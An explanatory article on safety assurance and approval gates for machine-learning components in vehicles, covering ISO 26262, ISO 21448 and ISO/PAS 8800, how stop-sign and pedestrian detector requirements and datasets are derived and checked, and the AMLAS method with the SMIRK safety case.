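# Safety assurance and approval gates for machine learning in vehicle control and driver assistance

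## What is being approved, and why are the usual software rules not enough?

Safety assurance for machine learning in vehicles is the engineering work of showing that software trained on data is safe enough to go into a car. Carmakers and their suppliers do most of this work. They write requirements, gather evidence from analysis and testing, and bring both to an approval gate, where work stops until named people have judged stated evidence against stated criteria. In many countries, a government authority also runs its own checks before the car can be sold, and a later change to the software can require a new assessment.

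Engineers write most of a car's software line by line, including embedded control, the software on a dedicated computer that drives a physical function such as braking or steering. A learned component instead gets its behaviour from training on data, as a pedestrian detector does from labelled road images. The International Organization for Standardization first published ISO 26262, the industry's main safety standard for vehicle electronics, in 2011. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a slide deck from the British vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, traces the standard's origins to a time of "commodity" systems. It credits the industry with nearly twenty years of practice in the standard, but only part of that practice carries over to learned components.

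### From camera to brakes

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Designs vary between makers.

A camera behind the windscreen records a stream of images. A detector takes each image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score. The detector is the trained part, usually a convolutional neural network, which passes the image through layers of small filters. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how perception software builds up a scene this way, from edges and textures to whole objects. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets the numbers in the filters, adjusting them until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images.

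From here on the chain is ordinary code. Tracking software links the boxes from one image to the next, often combines them with radar measurements, and estimates the object's distance and closing speed. Decision logic divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, which is two seconds at 20 metres and 10 metres per second. When that time falls below a threshold and the driver is neither braking nor steering away, the logic sends a deceleration request to the brake controller. The controller, a long-established type of embedded control system, turns the request into brake pressure at each wheel and keeps the wheels from locking.

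The division between trained and coded parts is changing, since makers are also adopting AI in decision-making modules, as Abbaspour and colleagues point out. But even when only the first component is learned, its errors affect every component after it. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any fault, gives the example of an AEB system that misidentifies a road sign on a highway as a vehicle ahead and brakes (ISO, 2022). In the design above, the tracking, the decision logic and the brake controller would all have worked to specification, because braking was the correct response to the box they received.

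So a release candidate goes to the approval gate, because approving the detector or the brake software alone makes little sense. A release candidate is a fixed version of the software, with both the code and the trained parameters frozen.

### Who is driving

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a driver-assistance system (ADAS) because it intervenes briefly and the driver remains responsible throughout. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is active. Engineers classify systems on a 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, which the engineering society SAE drew up and ISO uses in ISO 21448. "Fallback" here means taking over the driving, or bringing the car to a state of reduced risk, when something fails or the system reaches its limits.

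| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User, ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

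Level 2 is still driver assistance even when the driver's hands are off the wheel, because the driver has to keep watching the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system monitors the road instead. AEB does not fit neatly into these levels because it does not drive continuously, and ISO lists "emergency intervention systems" separately from Levels 1 to 5 in the standard's scope.

The last column refers to the operational design domain (ODD), which ISO defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These conditions can concern place, time, weather or the car itself, such as its speed. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-off driving feature designed for divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds.

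### The V-model, the safety case and the gate

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. Malfunctions can be random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that flips, or systematic ones, such as a programming mistake in every car of the series. To control both, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) presents a V-model as the reference process for development.

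Engineers work down the left arm of the V, starting by defining the function and its boundaries. They analyse its hazards, set a safety goal for each hazard, and break the goals down into requirements for the system, then for its hardware and software, until a programmer can implement one small unit. They then work up the right arm, testing the unit, the assembled software, the system, and finally the complete vehicle. Each test checks the specification at the same height on the left arm.

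Verification checks that a piece of work meets its specification, while validation checks that meeting the specification makes the vehicle safe in use. A team working on automatic emergency braking verifies its decision logic by feeding in a time to collision just under the threshold and confirming that the logic requests braking. It validates the function by testing, in traffic or simulation, whether that threshold prevents enough collisions without braking unnecessarily. If the threshold is wrong, the code can pass verification and still fail validation.

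The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Case*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, divides it into claims, argument and evidence. In the entry's braking example, the claim is that the team has achieved the safety goal "avoid unintended braking". Test reports alone do not make a safety case, because it also needs an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, for instance that engineers have implemented and verified every requirement they derived from the goal.

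People at the gate then judge the case, and two kinds of examination can inform them. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2018) defines an assessment as an examination of whether the product achieves the objectives of ISO 26262, done by assessors with a set degree of independence, and an audit as an examination of whether the process achieved its own objectives. Neither guarantees careful judgement. HORIBA MIRA reports "tick box" mentalities among users of ISO 26262, although the standard sets out what to do and leaves engineers to decide much of how to do it.

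### Rating a hazard

How strict the work has to be depends on the hazard. Engineers using ISO 26262 rate each hazardous event on three scales, which Abbaspour and colleagues set out in full:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure is the probability of being in the situation where the malfunction would do harm, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high).
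- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table then converts the combination into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D, the most. The rating below A is QM, for "quality management", which is not an ASIL and means that ordinary quality management is enough. Leaving out the zero classes, the table has 36 entries, and the sum of the three class numbers determines each rating. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Only one combination is rated D, and half are rated QM.

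Suppose a fault makes an AEB system brake fully on a busy motorway with nothing in the way. The team rates severity S3 because a collision from behind could kill, and exposure E4 because cars spend a great deal of time on motorways. If the team judges that nobody could react in time, it rates controllability C3 and the hazard gets ASIL D. If it judges that the driver can easily cancel the braking with the accelerator, it rates controllability C1 and the same hazard gets ASIL B. The ASIL determines which requirements of ISO 26262 apply, so the team's opinion of what a driver can do is enough to change the amount of work before release.

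The driver matters just as much in the opposite failure, when an AEB system does not brake but should. A team can argue that an attentive driver would brake anyway, so missing a pedestrian leaves the car no worse than one without AEB. This argument is fairly convincing for a function that almost never acts, but much less so for a system that steers and brakes for an hour while the driver's attention drifts. For this reason, Abbaspour and colleagues expect some systems to move to higher ASILs as automation increases.

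### Where a learned component does not fit

The V-model works as intended for the decision logic. A reviewer can compare the requirement to request braking below 1.5 seconds with the line of code that implements it. A reviewer cannot check the detector this way, because its specification would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and nobody knows how to write that definition. Engineers therefore train the detector, and use training data and performance targets in place of the missing specification. The network's numbers, often millions of them, have no individual meaning that a reviewer could check. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through how engineers derive performance targets from a hazard, using an object detector as the example.

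Code coverage also loses most of its value. It measures the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have executed, which is useful for decision logic because an unexecuted branch may hide a mistake. But a typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. One photograph of an empty car park executes nearly all of its code, so coverage can approach 100 per cent before anyone has tested the detector on a pedestrian. Engineers still need coverage to find mistakes in the code that runs the network, but it gives them almost no information about the trained numbers.

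A model may also receive out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in its training data. The network still returns an answer for them, sometimes with high confidence. Being out of distribution differs from being outside the ODD. A person in a carnival costume crossing a dry city street at noon may be inside a system's ODD but unlike anything in the training set. The training set may also contain plenty of snow even though the manufacturer has excluded snow from the ODD. Confining a system to its ODD therefore reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but does not remove it.

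Suppose the detector misses the person in the costume. The camera works, the code has no bug, and the network produced the output its training led to, so an engineer looking for a broken part will not find one.

### What ISO 21448 added

ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe and that danger comes from departures from it. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functions that are dangerous even when they work as built. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, and identifies machine learning as an area where the causes of such hazards are particularly relevant.

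A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in performance. ISO's examples of the first include an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system cannot process it properly. Examples of the second are a sensor with limited range and a classifier with limited accuracy. Either kind may do no harm for years, until a triggering condition activates it. In the road-sign case, the triggering condition is whatever circumstance leads the system to misidentify the sign, and the insufficiency is the existing weakness in perception.

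ISO says that functional insufficiencies, such as a badly trained detector, call for different measures from those in ISO 26262. It concedes that such a detector could be considered a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 already covers, because the flaw is present in every car like any other bug. But the distinction seems right in practice, because checking code against a specification does not help when the specification is incomplete. Teams following ISO 21448 search for potential triggering conditions, meaning those that could make the function go wrong. They judge how the system responds, and modify or restrict the function where the response is unacceptable. They evaluate known hazardous scenarios and also estimate the risk from undiscovered ones. ISO added a clause on the operation phase in 2022, so the search continues after sale.

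The search cannot bring the risk to zero. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. An acceptance criterion is the condition that the evidence must meet before anyone accepts that risk, for example a maximum number of incidents per hour.

Drivers can also be part of the hazard. ISO describes a Level 2 motorway assistant with a camera that monitors the driver. Harm occurs only if the assistant steers a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and the camera misses the inattention. In this analysis, engineers must plan for foreseeable misuse by the same driver who serves as a safeguard in a controllability rating.

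The two standards can lead to very different assessments of the same function. Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analysed a hands-off driving feature meant only for motorways. In the hazard they considered, learned perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, so the car offers the feature and the driver accepts. Under ISO 26262, they rated the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. This gives QM, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough, and they noted that the driver was responsible for activating the feature in the right place. In their SOTIF analysis, they kept S2 and C2 but did not use exposure to screen the hazard out. Because severity and controllability were both above zero, they had to assess the residual risk.

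The QM rating depends heavily on exposure. According to the table, the event would have been ASIL B with E4 instead of E2. For the sake of the example, the residual risk was only assumed to exceed the acceptance criterion. The case therefore shows that a QM rating does not prove an event is harmless, but it does not show how often the rating is misleading in practice.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 added

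Guidance specific to AI followed in December 2024 with ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", has less standing than a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems, extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies, and adds a model of how errors arise inside such systems. It leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. It also covers AI systems that ISO 21448 excludes because they do not depend on awareness of the surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

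One of the document's annexes analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another discusses what could count as a "software unit" inside a neural network. ISO's August 2024 draft also had headings on out-of-distribution data and on tailoring the software part of ISO 26262. The document concentrates on machine learning, but ISO states that it does not focus on the specifics of methods such as deep neural networks.

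The more important point for an approval gate is in the introduction, where ISO says that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk. It instead offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project. A team therefore cannot pass the gate by completing a fixed list of tests, and the people who sign have to judge whether the team's argument is sound.

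The lifecycle starts with that argument and with safety requirements for the AI system, which engineers derive from the requirements on the vehicle function. They then choose a model type, an architecture and protective measures around it. Each dataset has its own lifecycle, in which the team specifies, designs, builds, verifies, validates and maintains it, and links its requirements to the safety requirements in both directions. After training, the team verifies the AI system against its requirements and validates it within the larger system. Engineers use safety analysis to find the causes of any errors, and use the findings to revise the requirements, the data and the design. Once cars are on the road, the manufacturer monitors them and re-evaluates the argument. If it modifies the AI system, the new version needs approval again before it goes back into operation, according to Abbaspour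 and colleagues.

### Revisions under way

All three documents are due to be replaced, but not soon. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects to turn the AI guidance into full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define terms and concepts. Part 2 is to set general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle, as a foundation for later parts on particular methods such as machine learning. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision on 14 October 2025.

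A third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. The comment period on the second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed on 3 March 2026. HORIBA MIRA expected publication in the last quarter of 2027, "subject to change", which looks tight for a text still in working draft in spring 2026. Kugler Maag's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, an early consultancy forecast, predicted that the new edition would adapt the software part to machine learning and add guidelines on training data. The draft scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, which covers production and operation, still excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when nothing has failed. Under that wording, ISO 21448 and the AI standards would still cover a detector that misses a pedestrian even though all its parts are working.

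## How is a road hazard turned into a requirement a model can be tested against?

A hazard analysis describes what a vehicle has to do, such as stop at stop signs, while a detector outputs boxes and labels for one image at a time. Engineers have to translate the vehicle's requirements into requirements on those outputs before they can test the detector against them. Hawkins (2025) works through the steps for a self-driving car's stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which BSI, the British standards body, published to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account of the same example in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The numbers in the example are illustrative and don't come from a real product.

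### From missed signs to frames

The chain starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss in 1,000 miles of driving. Paterson and colleagues suggest deriving this number from the performance of a careful and competent human driver. Dividing it by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. For example, if the car may miss one sign in 10,000 miles and meets 100 signs per 1,000 miles, it may miss one in every 1,000 signs. These figures are hypothetical. Neither publication gives actual ones, although every later number in the chain is supposed to follow from them.

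The car gets many chances to see each sign. The camera delivers a stream of frames, the detector gives a result for each, and separate decision software judges when it has enough detections to act. From the frame rate and the decision logic, the system architect works out how many frames the detector has to get right. The example arrives at three safety requirements:

- When a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres, the detector finds it, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of frames.
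- Where there is no stop sign, the detector reports one in less than 1 per cent of frames.
- The reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

The distance depends on how fast the car may be going and how well it brakes on a bad road. Hawkins names these inputs but not their values. An older example, about pedestrian crossings, shows why somebody should check the calculation. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) required detection at 50 metres. They assumed a car at 60 km/h that loses 20 km/h every second, and calculated a stopping distance of about 50 metres. The car actually needs 25 metres, because it takes three seconds to stop at an average speed of 30 km/h. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The error is on the safe side, and a car braking half as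 hard would need the full 50 metres. But a reviewer could not have found the error from a list of requirements that gave only "50 metres".

The requirement limits false detections because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Hawkins words the limit so awkwardly that a literal reader could take it to allow false detections in up to 99 per cent of frames. Paterson and colleagues state it clearly as 1 per cent. At 30 frames a second, the rate of the camera in the pedestrian example, that still allows 18 false stop-sign detections a minute, so the decision software has to filter out nearly all of them.

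The position limit is meant to keep the car from responding to signs that apply to other traffic. For example, if the car mistakenly locates an exit-road sign on the main carriageway of a motorway, it may brake there.

### Misses that come together

A detector that meets the 95 per cent requirement can fail in one frame out of twenty. These failures are not independent, because a bent sign stays bent and fog lasts longer than the thirtieth of a second between frames. Ten misses in a row are therefore more likely than they would be if each frame failed independently, when the probability would be 0.05 to the power of ten, or about one in ten trillion.

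In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and tested it on series of ten images, each showing one sign as the car approached. The network was wrong on 7.89 per cent of the images. After a majority vote over all ten images, it was still wrong in 3.69 per cent of cases. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have failed in fewer than 0.06 per cent of cases. They attribute the difference to conditions that stay constant or change slowly during the approach.

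The researchers partly built in that persistence by adding the rain, haze and dirt by computer and keeping most of these effects the same throughout a series. The factor of sixty is therefore not a measurement of real traffic, though dirt on a real lens would probably behave much the same.

The wording of the requirement matters too, because an average over frames can hide an object that the detector never finds. If a detector finds nineteen stop signs in every frame and a twentieth in none, and each sign appears in about the same number of frames, it scores 95 per cent, but the car drives through one stop sign in twenty. Gauerhof and colleagues avoid this by requiring that, in a sequence of images, the detector miss no pedestrian in more than one frame out of five. That is looser per frame, but it applies to each pedestrian separately, so a detector that misses one person throughout fails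 the requirement. They could not check whether their own detector met it, because they lacked the software to evaluate it across frames.

A stop-sign requirement along these lines would count approaches instead of frames. The team would measure the share of approaches in which the detector finds the sign often enough, and early enough, for the car to stop. That share can be compared directly with the tolerable number of misses per 1,000 miles.

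### One score for three requirements

The next step is to choose a quantity that the people training the model can compute. Hawkins uses mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for object detectors, and requires a score of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

Mean average precision (mAP) builds on intersection over union (IoU), which compares the detector's box with the box a human labeller drew. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so a perfect match gives 1. A detection counts as correct if the label is right and the IoU is above a chosen limit, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector found. Accepting detections with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the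 mean of these areas over several object classes or several IoU limits.

Hawkins treats mAP as a weighted combination of the three safety requirements and says that the team has to justify the threshold against all three. The example contains no such justification, and the 0.90 threshold does not follow from the requirements. A detector that found 90 per cent of the signs without a single false alarm, but could never find the rest, would have an average precision of 0.90 and fail the 95 per cent requirement at any setting. A detector that reached 96 per cent recall with a steady precision of 94 per cent would also score 0.90, but would meet that requirement.

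The score also fits the safety requirement on false alarms poorly. Precision compares false detections with correct ones, whereas the requirement is stated as false detections per frame of road without a sign. A test set full of pictures of signs contains few such frames, so the detector has few chances to report a sign where there is none.

The safety requirement also limits position error in metres, whereas IoU compares boxes in pixels. Suppose the car judges distance from the height of the box alone. A box that lies inside the true one but is 10 per cent too small in both directions has an IoU of 0.81 and easily counts as correct. Yet it would put a sign that is 80 metres away at 89 metres, an error of 9 metres when the requirement allows 1.2. A map or a second sensor might correct this, but nobody could tell from the mAP figure that a correction was needed.

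Hawkins does propose a check, in which the team calculates distances from the video images and shows that an IoU bad enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. But the team needs to show the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres makes the detection fail on IoU. Otherwise a detector can pass the test and still put signs in the wrong place.

Paterson and colleagues describe two general ways to validate such a translation. Experts can review it, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose detector just meets the requirement and observe how the vehicle behaves. Simulation seems the better choice here, because it would quickly show the difference between the two imaginary detectors above. Neither publication reports such a simulation for the stop sign. Paterson and colleagues list defining precise safety metrics as an open question.

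### What the data has to contain

The score of 0.90 has to hold across a stated range of conditions. These are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, three levels of ambient light, signs that are up to half hidden, and signs with up to severe damage. From this and the performance requirement, Hawkins derives five requirements on the data:

| Requirement | What the example offers in support |
|---|---|
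| Images represent what the vehicle's camera will deliver | A different camera, with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Images from Germany, with irrelevant signs removed |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for the labelling staff, and random checks of their boxes |
| Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | Rare wildlife warnings merged into one class, and surplus speed signs left out |
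| The samples cover every viable combination of the conditions | Synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain |

The German images are the weakest part. Removing signs that do not exist in Britain does not add the British signs that Germany lacks, and the original set has only 43 classes. Germans also drive on the right, so most signs appear on the opposite side of the picture from where they would in Britain. These differences may matter little for stop signs, which look much the same in both countries, but the requirement covers all signs.

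Five years earlier, Gauerhof and colleagues judged a similar gap more strictly. They examined JAAD, a public collection of videos from North America and Eastern Europe, for use in detecting pedestrians at British crossings. They found that it failed because it lacked some British types of crossing. It also had no fog, no people with disabilities and nobody with an umbrella, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on it did poorly on pedestrians who appeared small in the image. Its log-average miss rate was 29 per cent for everyone taller than 50 pixels and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. This rate is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over settings with few and many false alarms.

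They also saw that if a box only has to contain the whole object, a labeller can satisfy the rule by drawing enormous boxes. So they added that no box may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest one that fits. The stop-sign example has no such limit.

Covering every combination of conditions is hard. The six features allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes of sign, while the whole German set contains only about 52,000 images. Many combinations are not viable, such as strong sun glare in the dark, but many of the others must have few real images or none. Hawkins fills the gaps with simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and has people check a random sample of the AI-generated images.

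### Approving a dataset

Reviewers have to sign off the data as well as the model, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes checks they could use. They first check that each data requirement is unambiguous, feasible and verifiable, states only one thing, and traces back to a safety requirement on the AI system. Then they apply pass/fail tests to the data.

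One sample requirement is for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 9,000 images fails, as does a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated. Another requirement allows up to 70 per cent of a pedestrian to be hidden. A pedestrian who is 70.0 per cent hidden meets it, but one who is 70.1 per cent hidden does not. A label of 70.0 per cent based on a wrong measurement also fails.

Checks like these catch mistakes in the labelling process, and a computer can run most of them, but bad data can easily pass. Ten thousand annotated pictures of the same street would meet the first requirement. A set in which every pedestrian is in full view would meet the 70 per cent limit, because it is only a maximum. The 10,000-image requirement also breaks the reviewers' own rule by stating two things. Abbaspour and colleagues want reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the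 operational design domain, but they do not show how to calculate this.

Hazard analysis of the dataset does more to determine what it must contain. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data and ask what would happen if the data were flawed in that way. If the car will drive at night, "no pedestrians at night" is an obvious flaw to consider, and it leads to a requirement that the dataset include those scenes.

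Reviewers also need to check how the team divided the data. ISO/PAS 8800 lists independence among the safety properties of datasets, meaning that information must not leak from the training data into the test data. Splitting consecutive video frames between the two is a common violation, because the model is then tested on near-copies of its training images. The stop-sign example sets aside 20 per cent of the images in each class for internal testing, but does not specify whether images of the same physical sign are kept together. In the German benchmark that Groß and colleagues used, each sign appears in a series of 29 or 30 images. If a team picked 20 per cent of those images at random, about 99.9 per cent of the signs would appear in both the training and test data, and the test would mostly measure how well the model recognises signs it was trained on.

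Separating the training frames from the test frames may not be enough. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public datasets for online mapping whose training and test data include the same places. Results dropped significantly when the researchers split the data by location.

### Independent verification and the fog test

In the stop-sign example, the team trains many candidate models and uses the internal test data to find those that meet the requirements. It picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and only then tests it on the verification data, which comes from people who took no part in development.

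They add images to this data from the extremes of each condition, and images of combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. They do not try to make the data typical. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but the score can't be used as a failure rate, because converting it into misses per 1,000 miles would require knowing how often each kind of scene occurs on the road.

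Fog gets a separate test, because the example wants the detector to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The test uses a tool by Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, which blends every pixel of an image with a fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × original pixel + ε × fog colour

The fog level ε ranges from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which turns it into a single solid colour. The detector's mAP stays at 0.90 up to ε = 0.5, where each pixel is an equal blend of the original image and the fog colour.

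Paterson and colleagues call the curve an "illustrative example" and say that the detector meets the robustness requirement only if ε = 0.5 represents denser fog than the car will encounter in normal operation. ε can be roughly converted to visibility using the usual optical model, in which the light that reaches the camera from an object falls exponentially with distance. For a sign 80 metres away, ε = 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility falls to 100 metres, ε rises to about 0.9, well past the point where the detector fails. The result would therefore support driving in light fog, but a team would have to exclude dense fog from the operational design domain or find better evidence. The result also lacks the comparison with a human driver.

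The formula also applies the same fog across the whole image, although real fog hides distant things more than near ones. The training data already contains fog generated by "simple mathematical models". If those models resemble the test formula, the network may do well partly because it has learned the formula.

Paterson and colleagues tested DeepCert on a much simpler task than stop-sign detection. They measured the plain accuracy of six small networks that classified 32-by-32-pixel images into seven speed limits. Haze seemed to have almost no effect on recognition of one speed limit, but this was because both convolutional networks gave that answer when the image contained nothing but fog colour.

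DeepCert can also use formal verification, which proves that no haze level up to a given limit changes the network's answer for a particular image. The experiments applied this to two of the simpler networks, using 30 images for each. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that such methods do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry. A team with a full-size detector would therefore probably have to rely on testing.

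Engineers have to repeat some of that testing on the car's own computer. They often store a model's numbers at lower precision so that it fits on small hardware, and this can make the model less accurate. Paterson and colleagues therefore have the team repeat the verification on the target hardware and check the result against the three original safety requirements.

### A detector with a QM rating

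Readers can follow the numbers from start to finish in Qualcomm's hands-off driving example, but not in the stop-sign example, which has no starting value. The hazard in Qualcomm's example is that learned software mistakes another road for a motorway. This hazard was rated QM but still needed a residual-risk assessment.

Abbaspour and colleagues then derived requirements for the software as a "proof of concept". The software must judge correctly in at least 99 per cent of cases whether the car is inside the operational design domain, make no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation, and update its confidence score at least five times a second. Their example target for the whole function is one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres.

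Five decisions a second are 18,000 an hour. If each update counts as a decision and the car travels at 100 km/h, the three limits compare as follows:

| Limit | Per hour | Per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at 99 per cent accuracy | 180 | 1.8 |
| One false classification in ten hours | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| One undesired event per million kilometres | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

The first two limits are in the same requirement but differ by a factor of 1,800. The software would need to be about 99.9994 per cent accurate to make only one wrong decision in ten hours.

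The limits can be reconciled if a "false classification" means a whole episode rather than a single decision. The software could then be wrong for six minutes at a stretch (1 per cent of ten hours), or 10 kilometres of driving on the wrong kind of road. The engineers seem unlikely to have intended this. A usable requirement would have to define what counts as one error and how long it may last.

A filter could close the gap if errors were independent. Offering the feature only after three decisions in a row agree would then reduce false offers to about one in 55 hours and add less than a second's delay. But these errors are probably even less independent than missed stop signs. When a road runs beside a motorway, a satellite position that is a few metres off can stay off for a long time and produce three wrong answers in a row. The filter would have to wait longer than the error lasts. Alternatively,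 the software could use a second source of information with different weaknesses, and Abbaspour and colleagues require it to combine satellite positioning, camera and radar. The team would need to measure how often these sources are wrong together.

Even one false classification in ten hours is 1,000 times the final target rate, so something after the detector has to keep 999 out of 1,000 false classifications from ending in an undesired event. Some will be harmless because the driver declines the offer or the road happens to be easy. Drivers will catch others. If they caught nine out of ten, the remaining protections would still have to stop 99 out of every 100 that were left. Nine out of ten may be optimistic, because a driver who has just accepted the offer is trusting the car to have identified where it is correctly. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know the conditions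 under which the feature is safe to activate.

If the measured risk is above the target, they propose tightening the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 or by updating the sensor data more often. But more frequent updates could increase the number of errors, because at ten decisions a second and the same accuracy, the software would make 360 errors an hour instead of 180.

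Another derived requirement is itself dangerous. If the car's estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres from the map within 30 seconds, the system has to alert the driver and slow the car to 10 km/h or less until it has recalibrated. Slowing that much on a motorway risks a collision from behind, so the team would have to do a separate hazard analysis of this requirement.

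## What does a complete safety case for a learned component look like?

A requirement and a dataset become part of a safety case once a team connects them to the claim that the component is safe enough for its role in the vehicle. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a public method for making that connection, developed at the University of York. The stop-sign example follows much the same steps. A Swedish group later used AMLAS to build a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, and published the complete safety case so outsiders can check the argument.

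### The six stages of AMLAS

A team works through AMLAS alongside development and goes back to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. The method involves 34 items, from the first description of the system to the last test report. Six of them are blank argument patterns that the York group supplies, and another six are the arguments the team produces by filling in those patterns. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram in which claims at the top lead down through reasoning to evidence at the bottom.

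Hawkins and colleagues do not list grounds for rejection, but these follow from what they require:

| Stage | What the team produces | What a reviewer can reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and the safety requirements on the component | Credit for a driver or second sensor that may not catch the error |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements, with validation results | A general accuracy score with no link to a hazard |
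| 3. Data | Data requirements, three datasets, a log of decisions and validation results | Missing conditions that nobody has justified |
| 4. Learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | A decision threshold with no recorded reason |
| 5. Verification | A result for every requirement, and a log of how the team got it | Test data that the developers had seen |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors, driving scenarios and integration test results | A predicted error with no safe response |

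In the first stage, the team specifies what the component has to do without mentioning machine learning. It can set less strict requirements if another part of the car would catch the component's mistakes. A human can also count as a safeguard, but the team has to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The team assumes that the requirements from the vehicle's hazard analysis are correct, so a reviewer has to look for evidence of this in the safety case for the whole vehicle.

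The second stage has to account for how much harm each error can do. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than reading it as 70, although a plain accuracy score counts the two errors equally.

The fifth stage requires independent verification data, as in the stop-sign example. The people who gather the data keep it from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the model to pass on those images without fixing the underlying weakness. Mathematical proofs can also serve as evidence, but only if the team relates them to real driving conditions. For example, a proof that small changes in pixel values don't change the model's output is little evidence of how the model performs in rain.

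The sixth stage applies to the first release and every later update. If the team assumed daylight, for example, the car has to check the light level and respond when the assumption no longer holds. A team that tests in a simulator also has to show that the simulator represents the real environment. The York group's pattern does not develop the claim that the test platform resembles the real one, so a team that fills in every template still has to write that part of the argument.

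### SMIRK and its empty road

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and its safety case. Borg and colleagues, from the research institute RISE and several Swedish engineering companies, believe this is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not write it. The detector is a small version of YOLOv5 with about 7.5 million parameters, so its scores don't show what current detectors can do. The case is worth studying because the code, the 185 gigabytes of image data and the test reports are public.

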